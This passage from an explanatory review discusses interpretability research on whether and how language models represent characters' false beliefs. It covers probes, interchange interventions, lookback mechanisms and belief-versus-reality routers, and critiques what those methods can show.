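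The experiment therefore identifies parameters that the model's performance on belief stories depends on, but it does not show that they are specific to belief. Stories about outdated photographs would be a useful control, because they also require the model to keep an old location separate from a new one. If damaging the parameters impaired performance on belief stories but not on photograph stories, the case that they are specific to belief would be much stronger.

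### What decoding cannot show

An accurate probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. A wet pavement carries information about the weather, and a scientist could train a classifier to read it, but the pavement does nothing with it. Mistral-7B may similarly carry some information about Noor's belief as a by-product of processing the text.

To rule this out, researchers have to change the information and show that the model's prediction about Noor changes accordingly, while its answer about what is really in the pitcher stays the same. They should also compare this effect with the effects of equally large changes in random directions and in directions for other properties of the story. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with random directions meets part of this standard, but none of the three BigToM tasks they used includes a question about what is really in the pitcher.

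The other problem is that a probe can be accurate because it detects something that correlates with belief. In these stories, whether Noor thinks a statement is true depends on two simpler facts: whether she saw the swap and whether the statement is true in the story. Her view matches the facts if she saw the swap and is the opposite if she didn't. A probe that detected only one of these facts would be right half the time, so detecting whether she saw the swap can't by itself explain the probes' success.

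If an attention head encodes both facts separately, a probe of the kind Zhu and colleagues used can classify at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75 percent. Their ten best heads averaged between 76.5 and 78.3 percent, each significantly above 75 percent in their statistical test. So these heads probably combine the two facts to some extent, but the margin is small, and the researchers picked the ten heads from hundreds while correcting the test for only ten comparisons.

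The probe that predicts both labels at once doesn't need any such combination. Each of the four rows pairs "saw" or "didn't see" with "true" or "false" in a different way, so the probe can identify every row from the two separate facts. In these stories, for example, "true for Noor but false in the story" picks out the same items as "Noor didn't see it, and the statement is false". This weakens the interpretation of the steering results, because the most effective direction came from this probe.

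Researchers could separate sight from belief by testing a probe on stories where the two diverge, after training it only on the original kind:

- A customer tells Noor about the swap. She didn't see it, but she should now think that the pitcher contains almond milk.
- The coworker swaps the milk and then swaps it back. Noor saw neither change, but her belief is true.
- Noor sees the coworker pour from an oat-milk carton that really contains almond milk. She saw everything but has a false belief.

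A probe that has learned "she didn't see it, so she's wrong" will fail all three, while one that reads Noor's belief should pass. Researchers should also test the probe on the coworker, who knows about the swap in both versions. If the probe attributes Noor's false belief to the coworker, it is detecting that someone is mistaken but not who.

A probe that reads Noor's belief should also handle new wording, such as "The pitcher does not contain oat milk", without further training. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method for reading truth from activations, and it failed once they added sentences with "not". If the probe fails in the same way, it may have learned to detect whether words in the statement match words in the story.

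A failed probe is weak evidence as well. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their probes with small neural networks, which can combine facts in more complicated ways, accuracy rose overall. The simpler probes had therefore missed some information about beliefs that was present in the model. But a more powerful probe can also work out Noor's belief by itself from the separate facts, in which case its success is weaker evidence about the model.

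### Is the omniscient view the model's own belief?

Zhu and colleagues say that the label "true in the story" reflects the model's own belief, because the model has all the information in the story. Bortoletto and colleagues also treat this omniscient view as the model's "self". If they are right, these experiments show that a model distinguishes its own beliefs from other people's.

But the label could also represent only the facts of the story, since the researchers assigned it from the story and not from anything the model asserted. A reader of a novel can keep track of what is in a fictional pitcher without believing the pitcher exists. This possibility matters for the claim that the model represents beliefs of its own, but not for whether it represents Noor's.

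Some of Bortoletto and colleagues' results suggest that the probe may be detecting something even simpler. It reached 95 percent accuracy in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and generally did well from the earliest layers. Something always changes in these stories, and the true statement describes the new situation. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting whether a statement matches the later part of the story, which hardly requires the model to believe anything.

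Stories that contradict what the model normally says about the world would help to show what the omniscient probe is tracking. In a story set in a world where whales are fish, "Whales are fish" is true, although the model would normally say it is false. If the probe classifies the statement as true, it is tracking the story, but if it classifies the statement as false, it may be tracking something closer to the model's own view. Researchers could also train a probe on plain factual statements and test whether it works on the facts of stories. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a related method that measures how far a probe's boundary between true and untrue statements moves when the definition of truth changes.

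A model's own belief should also affect what it says elsewhere. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposes checking whether changing one belief changes the others that follow from it. This check alone wouldn't separate belief from fiction. If researchers changed the model's representation of the milk in Noor's pitcher from oat to almond, the model should conclude that the drink is unsafe for a customer with a nut allergy, even if it is only keeping track of a story. A more informative test would change the state the probe reads for "whales are fish" and then ask the model about real whales without mentioning the story.

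Work on truth in general provides better evidence that models have beliefs of their own. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to probes for truth. They find that large models distinguish true statements from false ones well, and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes what the models do. Training the probes on varied data gives directions that work consistently across subjects, but coherence is only moderate. They conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts. That conclusion may be right even if the omniscient probes in the Noor experiments detect only what happened to the milk.

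## How models compute a character's belief

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a character's belief, but it doesn't show how the model computes that belief. To trace the computation, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another and see how its answer changes.

### Copying activations between two stories

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model answers "beer". If David fills the bottle instead and the question is still about Bob, the model answers "unknown", because the story doesn't mention Bob.

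The researchers ran the model on Bob's story and saved its activations at his name. They then ran it on David's story, replacing the activations at David's name with the saved ones, a procedure called an interchange intervention. The name in the text was still "David", but the model's answer changed to "beer". Since the researchers changed nothing else, the copied activations must carry something that the model uses to connect the question about Bob with the beer.

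Researchers can also copy just a subspace, a small set of directions within the activations. If $h_o$ is the activations in the original run and $h_c$ those in the other run, the new activations are:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P) h_o$$

$P$ picks out the part of the activations that lies in the subspace, and $I - P$ picks out the rest. In an invented example with two numbers, the original activations are (3, 5), the other activations are (7, 1), and the subspace is the first number, so the result is (7, 5).

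To test a theory of how the model works, researchers write the theory as a procedure with intermediate steps. They work out what the procedure would answer if the result of one step came from the other story, then make the matching swap in the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

### Order labels and lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance among others of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. The labels would be the same if the story were about David and a jar of tea.

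The model uses these labels to retrieve stored information. One copy of a label sits beside the information, and another is at a later token, where the model uses that information. The model finds the information by matching the two copies. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*.

Attention heads do the matching. A head computes a vector $q$ at the later token and a vector $k$ at each earlier one, and gives each earlier token a weight proportional to

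$$e^{\,q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose the exponent is 4 for the token with the matching label and 0 for one other token. The matching token then gets about 98 percent of the weight, so the head brings forward mostly what is stored there.

To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model appears to go through these steps:

1. **Labelling.** In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names and containers carry their order labels.
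2. **Binding.** In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold the labels for the second character and the second container, together with the label "second drink".
3. **Finding the right label.** By layer 34, copies of the labels for Carla and the cup have moved from the question to the last token of the prompt, a colon. They match the labels stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
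4. **Fetching the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

The most telling experiment tests the last two steps. In the original story, about beer and coffee, the answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, so the answer is "tea". In 80 pairs of stories with this structure, the researchers copied the activations at the colon from the second story into the original.

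| Layer at which they copied the activations | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| None | coffee |
| Any from 34 to 52 | beer |
| After 56 | tea |

"Beer" is what we would expect if the copied activations contained the label "first drink", which refers to tea in one story and beer in the other. If they had contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea", and if they had contained nothing useful, it should have kept answering "coffee". A simple association between the words of the question and an answer doesn't explain "beer", which is not the answer to either question.

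Another experiment tested whether the model uses two copies of each label. Swapping the order labels at the names and containers did not reliably change the answer, since both later copies changed together and still matched. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the copy used for the question changed, and the model named the other drink.

### Working out who can see whom

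In some stories, Prakash and colleagues added a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee, whereas the right answer without the sentence is "unknown". To find out how the model uses this sentence, they copied activations from a story where one character can see the other into a story where he can't.

| Activations copied | Layers at which the answer changed as predicted |
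|---|---|
| At the sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| At the question and answer | After 31 |
| At both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither copy worked by itself, but both together did. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model makes a label for the sentence about visibility and later uses that label to retrieve information in a lookback. If so, replacing only one copy of the label would prevent a match.

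The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves. When they blocked the model from passing information between certain sentences, the results suggested that the lookback retrieves the order label of the person being watched, which the model could then use to find what that person put in the container. They call this explanation speculative because stories with two characters can't show whether it is correct.

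### What the restaurant stories leave open

No character in the restaurant stories has a false belief, because each container is filled only once. A character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. A system that could represent who knows what, but not mistaken beliefs, could therefore answer every question. Chandra and colleagues' reduced programming language describes such a system.

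The prompt also told the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action. The model therefore didn't have to supply the link between seeing and believing, and might have followed the same instruction if an invented verb had replaced "believe". All the questions were about what someone believes, so the experiments don't show whether the model uses the same steps to answer questions about who poured what.

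Prakash and colleagues partly address the problem of false beliefs with the BigToM stories, such as the one about Noor and the swapped milk. Copying activations between versions in which the character does and doesn't know of the change switched the model's answer to the other belief, as their theory predicts. They also repeated the last-token experiment. Copying an order label from an unrelated story into Noor's changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk" in layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as in the restaurant stories.

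This is better evidence about false belief, but the researchers describe it as preliminary because BigToM doesn't allow all the swaps they needed. The subspaces that held the information also differed substantially between the two sets of stories, which counts against a uniform code for beliefs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct may still follow the same steps in both while storing the intermediate results differently.

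The evidence for this mechanism also comes only from models that do well on these stories. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and selected the three that scored above 80 percent both with and without sentences about visibility. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B, which did as well as any open model on Trott and colleagues' passages, scored 52 percent without those sentences and 36 percent with them. The experiments used only items that the selected models answered correctly, so they don't show why these models sometimes fail.

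The other two selected models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, showed the same pattern as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The researchers copied whole activations in these two models and didn't look for subspaces. In stories with three characters and no information about who could see whom, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still used the lookbacks. But none of the three models answered reliably when some of the three characters could see others.

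### A stored value and a choice between belief and reality

In a July 2026 preprint, Steele and colleagues use items in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They ask the model for either the colour Anna believes the cup is or its real colour, and trace the answer to two subspaces. The *value slot* holds a colour. The *router*, at the end of the question, determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one.

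The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the value slot. This automated method looks for a small subspace that controls the model's answer. Copying the contents of the right subspace from an item about a red cup into one about a blue cup should change the answer from "blue" to "red". They ran the search separately for beliefs that the text states and beliefs that the model must infer. In the second kind of item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it.

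In base models, a subspace found with either stated or inferred beliefs controlled answers about the other kind 74 to 97 percent as well as it controlled answers about the kind it was found with. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 47 percent for a subspace found with stated beliefs and tested on inferred ones, and 89 percent in the other direction. The two subspaces each have eight dimensions and share only about three. So the model seems to store both kinds of belief in a shared set of dimensions, with some additional information for the inferred ones.

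Changing what a character saw affects the models' answers when they have to infer the character's belief, but rarely when the text states it. When Steele and colleagues changed the text so that Carol saw Ben and not Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the other colour in 99 percent of 200 items, Qwen2.5-14B in 98.5 percent and Mistral-7B in 99.5 percent. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in all the Qwen items and 95 percent of the Mistral items. Steele and colleagues attribute the models' use of information about sight to a lookback like the one that Prakash and colleagues describe, but haven't located it in the activations.

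The value slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. A subspace trained to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about the real cup, and a subspace trained on the real cup also changed the answer about her belief. On average, the effect on the other kind of answer was 95 percent as strong as the effect on the trained kind in Qwen2.5-14B, 89 percent in Mistral-7B and 87 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Yet a probe on the activations at a colour word could classify the colour as believed or real with perfect accuracy. Here again, the probe finds information that isn't in the part of the activations that controls the answer.

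Steele and colleagues tested the router by copying a subspace from a text about another object in a third colour, such as one saying that someone believes a bowl is green. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is, to a question it would normally have answered with the cup's real colour, red. Copying a subspace from a statement about reality had the opposite effect. Both swaps worked on all 90 test items in each of the three main models. The answer never changed to the other text's colour, as it should have if the subspace carried a colour.

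The router for belief and the router for reality are also largely separate. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it had at most 28 percent of the effect. They had set the limit at 30 percent before testing Mistral and OLMo.

An interchange intervention might work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Steele and colleagues ablated (removed) the matching router during ordinary runs and measured how often the model still gave the right colour.

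| Model | Questions about belief | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router from the wrong position, had little effect. This is strong evidence that the models normally use the router to answer these questions. The evidence is more convincing for OLMo, because Qwen answered only 60 percent of the belief questions correctly even before the removal.

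In one control, copying the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the Qwen models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues got a similar result when they added their "think" vector to passages that already contained "thinks". Both interventions may have put the models into a state they don't normally enter.

### Ruling out copying and recency

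The main test items contain two colours in random order, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour or always naming the last one. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 87 percent of the inferred-belief items, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter whom Carol saw came first or last. Steele and colleagues therefore attributed part of its success to a preference for the last colour mentioned.

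Base models needed a few worked examples to answer both the belief question and the reality question. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so a model couldn't learn to copy the colour after a particular phrase. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in the one model where the researchers tried this, so it didn't depend on that one verb.

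Even with these precautions, a model could get every inferred belief right with one simple rule, which is to name the colour used by the painter whom the character saw. It could do this without knowing that people can be misinformed or that beliefs guide action. A test on GPT-4o mini goes slightly further by combining a stated belief with a later event. The model switched to the new colour in 91 percent of 80 items when the believer saw someone repaint the object, and kept the stated colour in 84 percent when the believer didn't see it. These results are consistent with the model updating a belief only when the believer gets new evidence, but the researchers couldn't examine GPT-4o mini's activations to see how it did so.

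### The same router for paintings, the past and hypotheticals

A painting, the past or a hypothetical situation can differ from present reality, just as a belief can. A cup that is blue now may be green in a painting, may have been red yesterday, and would be brown if someone had chosen another paint. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, ask whether a model separates all of these from reality in the same way. The title refers to the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that language sets up "mental spaces", such as a painting or someone's belief, in which a thing can have different properties than it has in reality.

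They trained a subspace to select the value in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and then tested it on beliefs, paintings and the past. Because copying a random subspace also changes some answers, they measured how much better the trained one did:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{other contexts} - \text{random}}{\text{own context} - \text{random}}$$

Each term is the share of answers that changed. For example, a subspace might change every answer in its own kind of context and 83 percent in the others, while a random subspace changes 37 percent. Transfer is then $(0.83 - 0.37)/(1 - 0.37)$, or about 0.73. Before running the tests, the researchers decided that 0.7 would count as evidence of a shared mechanism.

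| Model | Average transfer (range over three runs) | How it inferred beliefs from sight in the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) | Partly by the last colour mentioned |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) | By the last colour mentioned |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) | Unreliably |

All three averages passed the limit, though some runs of Qwen and Falcon fell below it. But their first paper found that, without examples, none of these models reliably inferred what a character believed from what she saw. With four examples, Qwen2.5-3B could make this inference, but it still couldn't keep a belief separate from reality when the two conflicted. Pythia had the highest transfer and showed the least sign of inferring beliefs. The second paper avoids this difficulty by stating the beliefs outright in these tests, but its results can't show that a model that can infer beliefs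 uses a shared router for them.

There is some evidence of sharing in a more capable model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the subspace that controlled inferred beliefs also controlled inferred facts about pictures almost completely. But this result concerns the value slot, which doesn't distinguish belief from reality. Routers in larger models can be quite specific. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the router for what someone *used to* believe did not work for what she believes now, although both used the same value slot. No one has yet tested whether larger models share one router between beliefs and paintings.

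Leslie took autistic children's results on false-photograph tests as evidence that belief has its own mechanism. A model that uses one router for both beliefs and paintings looks more like the learner Perner describes, with a general ability to keep alternative versions of a situation apart. Steele and colleagues don't compare their findings with the children's tests.

Perner's objection to the photograph test applies here too, since a painting of a green cup isn't wrong if the real cup is blue. A router that handles both paintings and beliefs might therefore treat them as alternative versions, without representing the belief as a mistake. An outdated signpost would be a better test. In these experiments, subspaces trained on paintings also transferred less well than the others. Shared control in a model is also a different kind of evidence from the pattern in autistic children. The equivalent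 of that pattern in a model would be damage that impairs answers about beliefs but not answers about pictures.

### Could the method find any computation in any model?

Interchange interventions can mislead researchers who search too freely for the part of the activations to copy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that the activations at each layer could produce any possible output.

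Under these assumptions, a flexible mapping can in effect identify the input from the activations, compute the proposed algorithm's answer, and set the activations to new values that produce that answer. The intervention then succeeds because the mapping has done the calculation, regardless of what the network does.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with sentences like one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, they matched a simple algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random parameters. With linear mappings, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, they got a near-perfect match only with trained models. The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable mapping from limited data, but the experiments show that they sometimes can.

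Prakash and colleagues' main results are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers copied whole activations without fitting any mapping. The answer "beer" appeared in these tests too. They also found subspaces that had the same effect by selecting from a fixed set of directions.

Steele and colleagues had to search for their subspaces, so their results depend more on safeguards. They used only linear mappings, tested them on new items, and compared the subspaces with random ones. They also looked for effects the search hadn't targeted, such as a subspace trained on belief that also changed answers about reality. The ablation is another safeguard because it adds no new information to the model. Running the same search on an untrained model would be a useful additional check.

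In the second paper, copying a learned direction changed 88 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while copying a single random direction changed 58 percent. The evidence for the router is the 30-point difference. Adding a random direction to the activations had effects ranging from 2 to 57 percent in three attempts, so comparing a steering direction with only one random direction can make it look much more or less effective than it is.

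A linear search, like a simple probe, can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The finding that the value slot doesn't separate belief from reality therefore applies only to the subspace that the search found. The model could still separate them outside that subspace at the same word.

These studies also differ in how far other researchers have checked them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) lists Prakash and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Both papers on the router are preprints by the same three people and cite each other for some results, so their agreement isn't independent replication. They also build on the lookback mechanism without repeating the experiments that identified it.

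### Belief attribution or general bookkeeping

These models may be computing what a character believes and keeping it separate from what is true. Or they may be doing general bookkeeping, recording which colour goes with which person, painting or time and looking up the right entry when asked. The experiments partly support both descriptions. The models respond correctly to who saw what, and removing the router stops them from answering with the believed colour. But they also use the order labels for containers and drinks, and the value slot for real colours as well as believed ones.

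The descriptions are compatible. People presumably remember what Sally thinks with some of the same memory they use for telephone numbers. General bookkeeping can therefore be part of belief attribution, provided that the model uses an entry under Sally's name as her view of the world. The marks of belief attribution set out earlier are a way to check how much of this the experiments have tested.

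| Mark of belief | What the experiments tested | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a particular agent | Labels that connect characters to drinks | Choosing between two people who disagree about the same object |
| It can be false | Believed and real colours that conflict | The believer's surprise when she finds out |
| It guides action together with desire | Nothing | What a character will do, given what she wants |
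| It can come from many sources | Statements of the belief, and sight | Hearsay, or an inference from a noise |
| It depends on how the believer thinks of the object | Nothing | Lois Lane's two names for one man |

The evidence for the first mark comes mostly from Prakash and colleagues, and the evidence for the second mostly from the work on the router. Nobody has yet shown that a single process in a model has both marks. The main test items for the router each involve only one believer, so the router might select "what someone thinks" without selecting whose thought it is. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be related to the labels at the end of the question in a lookback, but they haven't tested this.

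They did study one case with two minds, in which Anna knows that a cup is red and that Ben thinks it is blue. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for ordinary beliefs also controlled what the model said Anna thinks Ben believes, 90 percent as well as it controlled ordinary beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had a separate router. A general value slot with different routers would be a reasonable way to represent several people's views, but each of these results comes from one model.

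The missing tests of action matter most, because a belief representation must help predict what the agent does. An experiment in the second paper shows why we can't assume this. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna while red and brown ones go to Ben. Copying one subspace always changed the colour the model reported, but never changed who it said should get the object. A different subspace controlled that conclusion. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the conclusion 49 percent of the time.

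A model might likewise change its answer about what Sally *thinks* while still predicting the same action. Researchers could check this by repeating the test described earlier, in which they change the model's representation of her belief from "basket" to "box", with both the marble and a wasp that she wants to avoid. If the change makes the model predict that she will go towards the box for the marble and away from it for the wasp, but doesn't alter its answers about the real locations, the subspace functions as a belief about Sally and doesn't just supply the word that follows "Sally thinks".
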